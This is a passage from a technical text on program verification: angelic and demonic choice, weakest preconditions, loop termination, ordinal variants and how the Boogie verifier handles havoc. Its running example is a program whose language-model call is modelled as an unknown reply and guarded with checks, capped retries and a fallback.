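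One can also treat a contract as a game between an angel, who makes the angelic choices, and a demon, who makes the demonic ones. The program text gives the rules, and the state is the position. The angel wins if the final state satisfies Q. A player who must move but has no legal move loses, which matches the two empty choices above.

A strategy for the angel fixes a move for every position where it is the angel's turn. It is a winning strategy if the angel wins whatever the demon does. Back and von Wright prove that wp(S, Q) holds in a state exactly when the angel has a winning strategy from that state.

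The proof goes through the program construct by construct. At a demonic choice, the angel needs a winning strategy for every branch, so the weakest precondition is the conjunction of those of the branches. At an angelic choice, it is their disjunction, because a strategy for one branch is enough. For S; T, the angel first plays S to reach a state satisfying wp(T, Q), then plays T from that state. We can therefore determine who wins by calculating wp, without listing all the plays.

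The order of moves can decide the result. Suppose the program picks x and the model picks y, each either 0 or 1, and the program wants them to differ. If the model moves first, the game and its calculation are:

```
(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1); (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1)   { x ≠ y }

wp(x := 0 ⊔ x := 1,  x ≠ y)   =   0 ≠ y  ∨  1 ≠ y   =   true
wp(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1,  true)    =   true ∧ true       =   true
```

The program wins by setting x to 1 − y. If the program moves first, it has no winning strategy:

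```
(x := 0 ⊔ x := 1); (y := 0 ⊓ y := 1)   { x ≠ y }

wp(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1,  x ≠ y)   =   x ≠ 0  ∧  x ≠ 1   =   false
wp(x := 0 ⊔ x := 1,  false)   =   false ∨ false     =   false
```

Whichever x the program picks, the model may reply with the same number, so the program can't be sure of winning.

To guarantee x ≠ y, the program needs ∀y. ∃x. x ≠ y to hold if it moves second and ∃x. ∀y. x ≠ y to hold if it moves first. The second formula implies the first, and the same is true for any other condition on x and y, so the program can always guarantee at least as much by moving second.

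A check uses this advantage. The discount program is a strategy for the game `havoc y; choose d` with the goal 0 ≤ d ≤ 30. A program that pays an invoice before using a model to check whether it is genuine loses the advantage, because a later check cannot recover the money.

### Getting the strategy out of a proof

When a weakest precondition turns out to be true, we know that a winning strategy exists, but we may not know what it is. The Hoare logic of Mamouras produces the strategy along with the proof. Each line has the form t : {P} S {Q}. Here S may contain angelic choices, while t is a program without any that carries out a winning strategy for S. Three of the rules show how t grows:

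- If t : {P} S {Q}, then t : {P} S ⊔ T {Q}. The strategy ignores T.
- If s : {P} S {Q} and t : {P} T {Q}, then s ⊓ t : {P} S ⊓ T {Q}. The strategy needs an answer to both demonic moves.
- If s : {P} S {Q} and t : {R} S {Q}, then (if P then s else t) : {P ∨ R} S {Q}. The strategy tests the state to decide how to play.

For the program's move in the game above, with the model's y already known, the proof is short:

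```
x := 1                            :  {y = 0}          x := 0 ⊔ x := 1  {x ≠ y}
x := 0                            :  {y = 1}          x := 0 ⊔ x := 1  {x ≠ y}
if y = 0 then x := 1 else x := 0  :  {y = 0 ∨ y = 1}  x := 0 ⊔ x := 1  {x ≠ y}
```

Mamouras gives a longer example in which a controller must keep a room between 67 and 69 degrees Fahrenheit. The controller is the angel and sets the system to heat, cool or off. The environment is the demon and changes the temperature by at most one degree per step. It can't lower the temperature while the system heats or raise it while the system cools. The two take turns in a loop that stops only if the temperature leaves the range.

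The proof rests on a condition that holds before every pass of the loop: the temperature is in range, the system is heating if it is 67 degrees, and it is cooling if it is 69. From any such state, one step by the environment keeps the temperature in range. The controller must then restore the condition, and the proof for this step yields its code:

```
if t = 67 then m := heat
else if t = 69 then m := cool
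else m := off
```

The postcondition of the whole program is false, which no final state satisfies. Because the logic deals with partial correctness, the angel wins if the loop never stops, which is the aim here. Back and von Wright count an endless run as a breach of contract by our agent, so the controller would lose in their game.

Mamouras proves that the logic is complete, meaning that every valid triple has a proof, and the proof supplies a strategy. The theorem covers programs whose basic tests and actions are abstract symbols, described by a finite list of axioms. Deciding whether such a triple is valid takes exponential time in the worst case.

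### Why a language model is not an angel

Language models usually try to give a helpful answer, so it is tempting to treat a model call as choose y. The position of the two choices in the lattice shows what goes wrong:

```
S ⊓ T   ⊑   S   ⊑   S ⊔ T
```

Suppose a proof uses S ⊓ T and the real component is S. The proof still holds, because S refines S ⊓ T. If the proof uses S ⊔ T instead, replacing the choice with S moves down the refinement order. The proof may have relied on T alone, in which case none of its conclusions are guaranteed to hold for S.

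The proof of the payment program without a check relied on choose y returning y = b. The proof does not carry over to a real model, which may return more than the balance.

A different refinement step can't get around this. Back and von Wright explain that a refinement makes the game easier for the angel by adding angelic moves or removing demonic ones. Implementing an angelic choice does the opposite, since it removes all but one of the angel's moves. As Barman and colleagues point out, a refinement that ignores the rest of the program can only widen an angelic choice, so it never leads to a deterministic program. One has to prove that the code replacing the choice picks a winning value in this particular program. Mamouras's rules do this for ordinary code, but nobody can do it for a language model whose replies are unknown in advance.

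The angelic reading is still useful for ruling things out. Suppose the shop's owner wants the price of the 200-euro item to be at most 130, while keeping the limit of 30 per cent on the discount:

```
∃y. (0 ≤ y + 5 ≤ 30   ∧   200 − 2·(y + 5) ≤ 130)   =   false
```

The price would require a discount of at least 35 per cent. No reply can satisfy both demands, so buying a better model would not help.

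### Searching for a value that passes

A computer can sometimes implement angelic choice by trying values until one works. Floyd's eight queens program already relied on this. Barman and colleagues used the idea to create a method for developing algorithms. The programmer writes "choose" wherever the right code is still unknown, and a solver looks for choices that let the program finish without violating an assertion. When an assertion fails, the solver returns to the most recent choice and tries its next value.

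One of their examples is the problem of sorting an array of red, white and blue pebbles by swapping them, looking at each pebble's colour at most once. The programmer first writes a loop that repeatedly swaps two angelically chosen pebbles, followed by an assertion that the array is in order. The angel also chooses how many swaps to make. For one array of seven pebbles, the solver found thousands of successful runs, some with only three swaps.

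The programmer then replaced the choices with code one at a time. A version that moved to the next position after every swap had no successful run. The log showed that one swap had brought a blue pebble into a position that the program would never visit again. The programmer then used an angelic choice to decide whether to move on, and saw in the new logs that the program stayed at the same position when the current pebble was blue. The programmer wrote this rule as the missing line of code, and the finished program contained no choices.

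If the search fails for any input, the plan can't work for that input and can be ruled out. A successful search shows only that the plan can work for the inputs tested, and Barman and colleagues tested small sets of inputs.

Search also takes a lot of computation. Inserting n nodes into a binary tree by angelic choice gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ · n! possible runs, only one of which is correct. Backtracking remained usable up to about 10⁹ runs, while a solver that translates the program into a logical formula handled 8 × 10²⁰. Backtracking is slowest when the only assertions come at the end, because it can't detect a bad choice until then.

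With a language model, the candidates come from the model instead of from a list. Let W(y) stand for wp(S, Q), the condition that a reply must meet for the rest of the program to succeed. Suppose the program can test W, and compare a search through all the values v₁, …, vₖ of a finite type with a search through two replies from the model:

```
every value in turn:    W(v₁) ∨ … ∨ W(vₖ)             =   ∃y. W(y)
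two model replies:      ∀y₁, y₂. (W(y₁) ∨ W(y₂))      =   ∀y. W(y)
```

Exhaustive search implements angelic choice perfectly because it finds a successful option whenever one exists. Searching through model replies guarantees no more than a single unchecked call does, because the model may return the same bad value every time, so the program still needs a fallback. In practice, a second reply often succeeds where the first failed, though the success rate depends on the model. The program must also be able to discard a failed attempt, which is easy if the attempt only produced a draft but impossible if it sent a payment.

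Many coding agents now work this way. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes agents that branch over plans, implementations and repairs, run the code, and go back when an attempt looks poor. One of them, SWE-Search, explores alternative repairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have done well so far. The check is often a set of tests, which is weaker than W because a wrong program can pass them.

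Such a search mixes random and angelic choice, since the model draws candidates at random and the search keeps one that works. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) points out that most theories combining probability with nondeterminism make the nondeterminism demonic. It develops an algebra for the angelic case but does not apply it to agents.

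The check can also be a proof. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 propose proofs that an angel can win games involving physical processes. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked each proposal, so a bad one wasted time but could not produce a false result.

In one game, a forest department has to keep a predator and its prey above minimum numbers. The department is the angel and may add animals at the start of each round. The demon decides how long each round lasts and how many rounds there are. The department wins by adding enough animals to bring both populations to the levels where births and deaths balance, after which the numbers stay constant however long the game lasts. This works if neither population starts above its balance level and both levels are above the minimums. The system found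 a 49-line proof script for this game.

The prover's existing automation solved none of the five games in the study. A version of the system that gave GPT-5 the full history of its failed attempts solved two. When GPT-5 instead summarised what it had learned after each attempt, the system solved all five, within eight runs and a $24 budget for model calls. Kabra and colleagues also asked for the strategies themselves, expressed as a set of permitted moves for each stage of the game, and obtained verified ones for four of the five.

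## Loops, retries and unbounded choice

An agent that asks a model for one proposal after another until a check accepts one runs a loop, and the rules for wp and wlp so far cover only programs without loops. Working backwards through a loop is harder, because nobody may know how often its body will run. But the loop does the same as a single test of its condition B, followed, if B holds, by the body S and then the whole loop again:

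```
while B do S od   =   if B then (S; while B do S od) else skip
```

Let X be the unknown wp(while B do S od, Q). The rules for if, sequences and skip then give an equation with X on both sides:

```
X   =   (¬B ∧ Q)  ∨  (B ∧ wp(S, X))
```

Such an equation may have several solutions, called fixed points. For "while true do skip od" the equation reduces to X = X, which every predicate solves. This loop never stops, so its wp is false and its wlp is true. In general, wp is the least fixed point, the solution that implies all the others. The equation for wlp has wlp in place of wp, and wlp is its greatest fixed point, the solution that all the others imply. Monotonicity is enough to guarantee that both exist.

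### Counting the passes

Dijkstra's *On non-determinacy being bounded* builds the wp of a loop in stages. H(k) describes the states from which the loop is certain to stop after at most k passes, with Q true at the end:

```
H(0)      =   ¬B ∧ Q
H(k + 1)  =   (¬B ∧ Q)  ∨  (B ∧ wp(S, H(k)))
wp(while B do S od, Q)   =   ∃k. H(k)
```

Hoare's division program has the loop "while y ≤ r do r := r − y; q := 1 + q od", with all variables non-negative. If we ask only for termination, so that Q is true, the stages are

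```
H(0):   r < y
H(1):   r < 2·y
H(k):   r < (k + 1)·y
```

Some k satisfies the last line exactly when y > 0, which is the precondition that total correctness required of this program.

For wlp, one starts from true and removes states. Stage k + 1 removes the states from which some run can end outside Q after exactly k passes. As k rises, the stages for wp grow and those for wlp shrink. Greg Nelson's order on commands, which Bonsangue and Kok compare with Back's refinement order, takes both changes into account. It places T above S if, for every Q, wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) and wlp(T, Q) implies wlp(S, Q). In this order, a loop that aborts after k passes approximates the full loop, and a larger k gives a better approximation.

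### Invariants and variants

In practice, people rarely calculate the stages. They look for an invariant I, a condition that holds before and after every pass, and a variant V, an integer expression that every pass lowers. Four things then need proof:

```
I ∧ B          ⇒  wp(S, I)         a pass preserves I
I ∧ B          ⇒  V > 0            V is positive before every pass
I ∧ B ∧ V = v  ⇒  wp(S, V < v)     a pass lowers V
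I ∧ ¬B         ⇒  Q                I is strong enough at the end
```

Together they show that I implies wp(while B do S od, Q), since a positive integer cannot decrease forever. The two lines about V are unnecessary for wlp.

Apt, in *Ten Years of Hoare's Logic*, applies rules of this kind to a loop with demonic choice in its body. The program takes a positive integer x and divides out all its factors of 2 and 3, counting them in a and b, which start at 0:

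```
do 2 divides x or 3 divides x →
    if 2 divides x → x := x/2; a := a + 1
    [] 3 divides x → x := x/3; b := b + 1
    [] 4 divides x → x := x/4; a := a + 2
    fi
od
```

If z is the initial value of x, the invariant is z = x·2ᵃ·3ᵇ. The variant is the number of factors of 2 and 3 still in x. For x = 12, the variant starts at 3, and the loop makes three passes, or two if it uses the branch for 4. Because the choice is demonic, all three branches must preserve the invariant and lower the variant.

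### Asking again until a reply passes

Now suppose the shop's program keeps asking the model for a discount until the reply is in range. Let C be the check 0 ≤ y ≤ 30:

```
havoc y;
while ¬C do havoc y od
{ C }
```

The stages for the loop are

```
H(0)   =   C
H(1)   =   C ∨ (¬C ∧ ∀y. C)   =   C
```

The second line simplifies because ∀y. C is false, since y could be 45. All later stages are also C, so the loop is guaranteed to terminate only if its body never runs. The havoc before the loop then turns C into ∀y. C, so the wp of the whole program is false. The loop runs forever if the model returns 45 every time, which could easily happen with a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

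The wlp is the predicate true, because X = true solves the equation X = C ∨ (¬C ∧ ∀y. X) and no solution can be greater. So any reply that exits the loop is valid, but the proof doesn't guarantee that one ever will.

For other postconditions, the wlp of the program is ∀y. (C ⇒ Q), the same as for `havoc y; assume C`. A computer can't execute `assume C`, but it can discard a reply that violates C and request another. If no reply satisfies C, the assumption is a miracle and the loop runs forever, and under partial correctness both satisfy every postcondition.

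A fairness assumption could restore termination by excluding runs that pass over an available option forever, but a program cannot impose fairness on its supplier's model. If the model samples its replies at random, the useful question is how likely a retry is to succeed, but wp contains no probabilities.

### A cap and a fallback

A programmer can make the loop stop by limiting the number of tries to K and adding a fallback:

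```
i := 0; ok := false;
while ¬ok ∧ i < K do
    havoc y;
    ok := (0 ≤ y ≤ 30);
    i := i + 1
od;
if ok then skip else y := 0
{ 0 ≤ y ≤ 30 }
```

The variant is K − i. It is positive before every pass, because the loop's condition includes i < K, and each pass lowers it by one. The invariant I says that i has not passed K and that ok is true only if the current reply is valid:

```
I   =   i ≤ K  ∧  (ok ⇒ 0 ≤ y ≤ 30)
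```

Working backwards through the body, the assignment to i turns i ≤ K into i + 1 ≤ K, and the assignment to ok makes the other half trivial:

```
wp(body, I)   =   ∀y. (i + 1 ≤ K  ∧  (0 ≤ y ≤ 30  ⇒  0 ≤ y ≤ 30))
              =   i < K
```

The loop condition guarantees i < K, so every pass preserves I. At the start, i is 0 and ok is false, so I holds if K ≥ 0. After the loop, either ok is true and the invariant implies 0 ≤ y ≤ 30, or the fallback sets y to 0. The wp of the whole program is therefore true for every K ≥ 0.

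The proof works for K = 1, K = 100 and even K = 0, when the program never calls the model and always grants a discount of 0. A larger K can only make the fallback rarer, by an amount that depends on the model. SEVerA, the system for generating and verifying agent programs, also guards its model calls with a limited number of retries and a fallback.

The cap also limits the running time if each call has a timeout. With five tries and a timeout of 30 seconds, the program waits at most 150 seconds for the model. A solution sheet from the University of Toronto quotes a textbook's view that "specifying termination without a practical time bound is worthless", on the grounds that nobody can observe nontermination. An unlimited retry loop would fail this standard even with a proof that it always stops.

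### Continuity

Dijkstra's formula ∃k. H(k) gives the least fixed point only if it solves the equation for X. It does so if the loop's body S has a property called continuity. Take any sequence of predicates P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, each of which implies the next. S is continuous if, for all such sequences,

```
wp(S, ∃r. P(r))   =   ∃s. wp(S, P(s))
```

The left side requires every run of S to end in some P(r), where r may differ between runs, while the right side requires a single P(s) that covers all the runs. If S has only finitely many possible results, the two sides agree, because the largest r needed for any result covers them all.

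With infinitely many results, there may be no largest r. The command x:[true, x ≥ 0] sets x to an arbitrary natural number. If P(r) is x ≤ r, then

```
wp(x:[true, x ≥ 0],  ∃r. x ≤ r)   =   true
wp(x:[true, x ≥ 0],  x ≤ s)       =   false      for every s
```

Every natural number is below some limit, but no single limit is above them all, so this command is not continuous. The command `havoc y` is also not continuous if y can be any integer.

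Dijkstra proved that every program in his own language is continuous, because each guarded if has finitely many branches. So no program in that language can set x to an arbitrary natural number and be certain to terminate. The obvious attempt is

```
go := true; x := 0;
do go → x := x + 1
[] go → go := false
od
```

This loop can stop at any natural number, but it can also run for ever. Adding the condition x < N to the upper guard makes it stop, but then x cannot exceed N. In general, a program with finite choice that is certain to terminate has a longest run from each initial state, and only finitely many results. Apt derives this from König's lemma. The possible runs from one initial state form a tree with finitely many branches at each step. If there were runs of every length, then by the lemma the tree would also contain an infinite run, and the program would not be certain to terminate.

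The converse also holds, by a short argument that Dijkstra owed to Carel Scholten and gives in *The equivalence of bounded nondeterminacy and continuity* (1982). If S is not continuous, there is a state from which S is certain to terminate with some P(k) true, but no particular P(k) is certain to be true. Running S from that state and then setting x to the smallest k for which P(k) holds gives a program that terminates, but the final value of x has no upper limit.

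Partial correctness avoids the problem. The stages for wlp are conditions that must all hold, and one can swap the order of "for every stage" and "for every result" even if there are infinitely many of both. The ordinary invariant rule therefore still works for loops that contain havoc.

### A loop that always stops, with no limit on its steps

Dijkstra's example of the difficulty, with "natural number" in place of his "positive integer", is a loop that counts a positive x down to 0 and replaces a negative x with an arbitrary natural number:

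```
do x > 0 → x := x − 1
[] x < 0 → x:[true, x ≥ 0]
od
```

It stops from every initial state. If x starts at −1, the first pass sets it to some natural number n, and n more passes bring it to 0. But n could be anything, so nobody can give a limit on the number of passes in advance. The stages for the postcondition true are

```
H(0):       x = 0
H(1):       0 ≤ x ≤ 1
H(k):       0 ≤ x ≤ k
∃k. H(k):   x ≥ 0
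```

No stage contains a negative x, because that would require a single k at least as large as every natural number. So Dijkstra's formula gives x ≥ 0, although the loop also terminates when x starts negative.

Boom (1978), in *A Weaker Precondition for Loops*, repaired the formula by continuing the stages past the natural numbers. Ordinals are numbers that make this possible. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other natural numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Stage ω collects everything from the finite stages, and the next stage applies the equation once more:

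```
H(ω)       =   x ≥ 0
H(ω + 1)   =   x = 0  ∨  (x > 0 ∧ x − 1 ≥ 0)  ∨  (x < 0 ∧ ∀n ≥ 0. n ≥ 0)
           =   true
```

Further stages change nothing, so true is the least fixed point. An infinite stage number summarises infinitely many cases, each of which ends after finitely many steps. Boom stresses that it does not mean an infinite running time.

The variant has to change as well. Suppose an integer variant V had the value v at x = −1. The first pass might set x to v, and v more passes would follow. To be positive before each of them and fall every time, V would have to be at least v after the first pass, so that pass did not lower it. An ordinal variant works:

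```
V  =  x    if x ≥ 0
V  =  ω    if x < 0
```

The first pass from a negative x lowers V from ω to a natural number, and every later pass lowers it by one. This proves termination because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. In *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment*, Apt and Plotkin (1986) state a loop rule with ordinal variants and apply it to a similar program. They credit Back with first noticing, in 1981, that integer variants were not enough.

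Robert Floyd had already allowed variants of a more general kind in 1967, and Dijkstra (1982), in *On weak and strong termination*, illustrates them with pairs of natural numbers. Imagine an agent that may ask a model for x more plans and has y steps left in its current one. In each pass it either requests a new plan, which lowers x by one and sets y to any natural number, or carries out a step, which lowers y by one. The variant is the pair (x, y), with x compared first:

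```
(2, 0)  →  (1, 5000)  →  (1, 4999)  →  (0, 12)  →  (0, 11)  →  …  →  (0, 0)
```

The agent always finishes, but as long as it can request another plan, nobody can give a limit in advance on how many steps it will take. Dijkstra calls this weak termination. If there is a limit, he calls it strong termination. Filliâtre, in *An example from EWD 673*, wrote the same loop for the program verifier Why3. The arbitrary number comes from a function that has no body and returns a result of at least 0, and the variant is again the pair.

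### The argument over bounded choice

Dijkstra found it reassuring that his language had no command for choosing an arbitrary positive integer, and *On non-determinacy being bounded* gives two reasons. First, the command would have made his rule for loops wrong, as the countdown loop shows. Replacing the command with the attempt that may run for ever makes x ≥ 0 the correct answer again. Second, a machine carrying out the command would have to choose among infinitely many possibilities in a finite time, so he thought nobody could implement a language containing it. He also saw little use for variants beyond the natural numbers.

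Boom answered that the loop rule was at fault and that unbounded choice needs no such machine. His example is a computer being designed before its page size is decided. An early version of the software can begin with "page size := arbitrary positive integer", and the designers replace this line once they have picked a number. In the refinement calculus, page size := 4096 refines it. The same argument applies to havoc y in a proof about a model call, since havoc only represents how little the programmer knows about the reply and no machine ever runs it. Ordinals can also help when a program contains no choice. The Ackermann function grows so fast that an integer variant for its usual loop is about as complicated as the function itself, but Boom gives an ordinal variant in one line.

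In 1980, Back allowed unbounded choice in program descriptions and used a logic whose formulas can have infinitely many parts, so that ∃k. H(k) could be written as an infinite "or". However, he limited his refinement proofs to a narrower class of descriptions to avoid the trouble with wp. Apt and Plotkin recount that another of his 1980 papers defined loops using only the finite stages, and that he noted himself that this did not capture termination correctly.

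Apt and Plotkin carry the stages through the ordinals and prove that the resulting wp matches the possible runs of the program. They also prove that no cleverer definition could have saved continuity. Their argument uses a program with a natural number x:

```
havoc x;
while x > 0 do x := x − 1 od
```

The program always ends with x = 0, so it is equivalent to x := 0. Suppose a shortened version runs forever if the loop has not finished after k passes. For every k, x may be larger than k, so the shortened program either sets x to 0 or never stops. A continuous theory defines the meaning of a loop as the limit of its shortened versions. These all behave the same way, so their limit does too, and the theory would give a program that always stops the same meaning as one that might not.

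Dijkstra eventually gave up the restriction too, in *A simple fixpoint argument without the restriction to continuity* (Dijkstra and van Gasteren, 1986) and in his 1990 book with Scholten, which also allows unbounded choice.

### How hard it is to decide termination

Unbounded choice makes termination harder to confirm. For a program with finite choice, a computer can confirm termination from a given state by following all the runs side by side until the last one stops. If some run never stops, the computer may never be able to determine this, which is the usual halting problem. If the program can choose any natural number, the computer may be unable to confirm termination even when every run stops, because there can be infinitely many runs to follow.

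A program with random assignment, a command that sets a variable to an arbitrary number, always terminates if, for every infinite sequence of choices, it stops at some step. Logicians call the class of problems of this form Π¹₁, and Chandra proved in 1978 that deciding termination under random assignment is one of the hardest problems in the class. Apt and Plotkin prove this in their own setting, using a program that receives the description of a possibly infinite tree and walks down from the root, choosing an arbitrary number at each point to decide where to go next, until it leaves the tree. The program always terminates exactly when the tree has no infinite branch, and deciding that was already known to be as hard as any problem in Π¹₁.

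With unbounded choice, no general method can decide whether a program terminates, even if it can look up the truth of every statement of ordinary arithmetic. It also follows that if the conditions in a proof can be only statements of arithmetic, no finite list of proof rules is enough to prove every correct program correct. For every ordinal that a computer can describe, Apt and Plotkin find a terminating program that needs a larger ordinal as its variant.

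These results concern all possible programs, so a proof about one particular program can still be easy. For example, the termination proof for the capped retry loop needed only the variant K − i.

### Replies with a token limit

A real model call does not offer infinitely many replies. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the program or the supplier limits their number. With a list of 100,000 tokens and a length of 1,000, the number of full-length replies is

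```
100,000^1,000   =   (10^5)^1,000   =   10^5000
```

The set of shorter replies is finite, so a call that returns one of them is continuous, and Dijkstra's formula ∃k. H(k) is correct for loops that contain the call. The wp of the unlimited retry loop is still false, because the loop never terminates if the call keeps returning the same bad reply.

There are too many replies to enumerate. A computer that had checked 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

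Finite choice also makes integer variants possible again, in principle. If the model supplies the natural number in the countdown loop and N is the largest number that fits into a reply, then N + 1 can replace ω as the variant's value when x is negative. But the proof then depends on N, so someone has to check it again whenever the supplier raises the token limit, while the proof with ω holds for every limit.

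## How program verifiers handle havoc

A program verifier can use a single formula and a solver to prove a property for all 10^5000 replies, which are too many for any computer to try. Several tools, including Dafny, do this by translating their programs into Boogie, a language and verifier from Microsoft Research. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) describes how Boogie replaces calls and loops with simpler commands, removes the assignments, and calculates a weakest precondition for the solver.

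### Calls and loops

Boogie verifies one procedure at a time and does not look inside the procedures it calls. A call becomes an assertion, a havoc and an assumption. Suppose a procedure transfer(y) requires 0 ≤ y ≤ b and promises to lower the balance b by y. Then "call transfer(y)" becomes

```
assert 0 ≤ y ≤ b;         precondition
old := b;
havoc b;                  the variables that transfer may change
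assume b = old − y        postcondition
```

This is Morgan's specification statement, written out. Boogie separately checks the code of transfer against the same specification. If a procedure has no code, as with a language model, Boogie assumes its postcondition without checking it. A model call with no precondition or postcondition reduces to havoc y.

For a loop, Boogie needs an invariant I, which the programmer or another tool supplies. It replaces "while B do S od" with

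```
assert I;
havoc every variable that S changes;
assume I;
(assume B; S; assert I; assume false)  ⊓  assume ¬B
```

The havoc and the assumption after it produce an arbitrary state that satisfies I, which covers the start of every pass. The left branch runs the body once from that state and checks I again. Then "assume false" discards the run, which was needed only to test the invariant. The right branch continues with the code after the loop, where the verifier can assume only I and ¬B about the variables that S changes. All other variables keep their values, so the invariant need not mention them.

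Boogie proves only partial correctness, so the unlimited retry loop verifies even with `true` as its invariant. For termination proofs, *SV-LIB 1.0* has a "decreases" annotation, which states the loop's variant.

### The payment program as a formula

Take the payment program with the check y ≤ b, starting from a balance of at least 0. Once Boogie has replaced the model call and the if, the program is

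```
assume b ≥ 0;
havoc y;
(assume y ≤ b; b := b − y)  ⊓  assume y > b;
assert b ≥ 0
```

Next, Boogie gives a variable a new name whenever its value changes, which allows it to turn assignments into assumptions:

```
assume b₀ ≥ 0;
(assume y₁ ≤ b₀; assume b₁ = b₀ − y₁)  ⊓  (assume y₁ > b₀; assume b₁ = b₀);
assert b₁ ≥ 0
```

Both branches can use the name b₁, since only one of them runs. Barnett and Leino explain in *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs* that the new variable is in effect assumed to have had the right value all along. A program without assignments, like this one, is called passive.

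The havoc has disappeared. The later commands refer to y₁, and nothing before them restricts its value.

The weakest precondition of the passive program is equivalent to

```
b₀ ≥ 0  ∧  ((y₁ ≤ b₀ ∧ b₁ = b₀ − y₁) ∨ (y₁ > b₀ ∧ b₁ = b₀))   ⇒   b₁ ≥ 0
```

This formula is the verification condition. The program is correct if the formula is true for all values of b₀, y₁ and b₁. Solvers usually look for an exception, as the prover Simplify did according to Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*. They negate the formula and search for values that satisfy the result:

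```
b₀ ≥ 0  ∧  ((y₁ ≤ b₀ ∧ b₁ = b₀ − y₁) ∨ (y₁ > b₀ ∧ b₁ = b₀))   ∧   b₁ < 0
```

No such values exist, because b₁ is at least 0 in both branches, so the proof is complete.

The formula would be the same length whether y had two possible values or infinitely many, because havoc added one variable rather than a list of cases. Angelic choice is harder to handle because its "there is" becomes "for all" when the solver negates the formula, so the solver can no longer satisfy the negated formula by finding a single value of y.

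### Keeping the formula small

The rule for "if B then S else T" uses the postcondition Q twice, once in wp(S, Q) and once in wp(T, Q). Each such command in a sequence therefore doubles the number of copies of Q, so n commands produce 2ⁿ copies, and twenty produce more than a million. Leino points out that an abbreviation for Q would shorten the formula but wouldn't reduce the prover's work, since it would still have to process Q just as many times.

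Flanagan and Saxe solved this problem for ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, by making the program passive first. The size of their formula grows at most with the square of the program's size, and almost linearly in practice. Leino later traced the improvement to an equation that holds only for passive commands:

```
wlp(S, Q)   =   wlp(S, false) ∨ Q
```

Here wlp(S, false) describes the states from which S cannot finish normally. From any other state, some run of S finishes and leaves the state unchanged, so Q must already be true. The equation fails for assignments. If S is x := x + 1 and Q is x = 5, the left side is x = 4 and the right side is x = 5.

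Together with the earlier equation wp(S, Q) = wp(S, true) ∧ wlp(S, Q), this gives a rule for choice in which Q appears once:

```
wp(S ⊓ T, Q)   =   wp(S, true) ∧ wp(T, true) ∧ ((wlp(S, false) ∧ wlp(T, false)) ∨ Q)
```

Barnett and Leino reduced the size further, to linear in the size of the passive program. They give each block of code a variable that is true if every run from that block onwards is correct. For the payment program, the equations are

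```
start   =   (b₀ ≥ 0  ⇒  pay ∧ keep)
pay     =   (y₁ ≤ b₀ ∧ b₁ = b₀ − y₁  ⇒  end)
keep    =   (y₁ > b₀ ∧ b₁ = b₀  ⇒  end)
end     =   (b₁ ≥ 0)
```

The solver has to show that the four equations together imply "start". Each block needs only one equation, however many paths lead to it, because b₁ stands for the same number everywhere in a passive program. With assignments, the value of "end" would depend on the value of b when the run reached that block.

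### Havoc with linked variables

Suppose a model returns a price range, stored in the variables low and high. In Boogie, a declaration can include a "where" clause, which restricts the values that havoc may pick:

```
var low: int where low ≤ high;
var high: int;
```

If high is 100 before the call, it matters whether one havoc command changes both variables or two commands change them in turn:

```
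havoc low, high          ∀low, high. (low ≤ high ⇒ Q)
havoc low; havoc high    ∀low. (low ≤ 100 ⇒ ∀high. Q)
```

The single command replaces both values and then applies the clause, so it allows the range 200 to 300. The two separate commands compare the new low with the old high, which rules that range out. They then pick high freely, so they also allow low = 50 with high = 10, which violates the clause. Allowing this invalid pair can at worst make the proof of a correct program fail. Excluding the valid range is more dangerous, because the verifier could accept a program that breaks when the prices run from 200 to 300.

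*Why Just Boogie?* (Ameri and Furia, 2016) translates Boogie programs into WhyML, the language of the verifier Why3. The translation has to preserve this behaviour, so it picks all the new values before it assumes the clauses. *SV-LIB 1.0* also defines havoc as replacing the values of all the listed variables at once.

### Reading a failed proof

If the programmer deletes the check from the payment program, the solver searches for values that satisfy

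```
b₀ ≥ 0  ∧  b₁ = b₀ − y₁  ∧  b₁ < 0
```

The verifier might find the counterexample b₀ = 0, y₁ = 1 and b₁ = −1. Since y₁ stands for the model's reply, the programmer can replace the call with y := 1 and see the balance of an empty account fall to −1. A counterexample in *SV-LIB 1.0* must likewise give a value for every havoc and specify the branch taken at every choice, so that another tool can check it.

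With loops, the solver's values may describe a state the program cannot reach. For example, the capped retry loop sets ok to true only when the reply y is between 0 and 30. The loop encoding havocs i, ok and y, and if the programmer supplies only i ≤ K as the invariant, it does not constrain ok or y. The solver can then return the unreachable state ok = true and y = 45 after the loop. Adding "ok ⇒ 0 ≤ y ≤ 30" to the invariant removes this counterexample.

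One way to check whether an error is real is to unroll the loop, replacing it with a few copies of its body. This needs no invariant, but it covers only runs with that many passes. Dardinier, Parthasarathy and Müller (2022) explain in *Verification-Preserving Inlining in Automatic Separation Logic Verifiers (extended version)* that a verifier may still report false errors if its logic is incomplete or its solver too weak. They also found that unrolling can itself cause a false error in some verifiers with more elaborate rules about memory.

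Sometimes the solver gives up or runs out of time and provides no values. *SV-LIB 1.0* has the answer "unknown" for cases in which the verifier reaches no conclusion. Ameri and Furia give an example in which i starts at 0 and rises by 2 until it reaches 10. Boogie failed to confirm the invariant "there is an integer j with i = 2·j", although it is obviously true. Ameri and Furia suspect that the cause is the solver's heuristics for formulas with "for all" and "there is". Why3 could prove the invariant with a different solver, CVC4. In Boogie, the programmer can get round the problem by adding a variable k and maintaining i = 2·k, so that the solver does not have to find j.

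Verifiers can also accept incorrect programs. In the same paper, Boogie verified a small procedure with a contradictory postcondition, but Why3 rejected the translated version. To guard against such verifier bugs, Parthasarathy and colleagues modified Boogie to produce a proof for each successful run, which the proof assistant Isabelle checks. The proof shows that the program is correct if the verification condition is true. It covers the treatment of loops, the passive form and the final formula, but not the earlier replacement of calls or the solver's answer.

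### Arbitrary values in four languages

Verification languages differ in how a programmer writes an unknown reply and where any restriction on it goes:

| Language | Unknown integer reply | Where a restriction goes |
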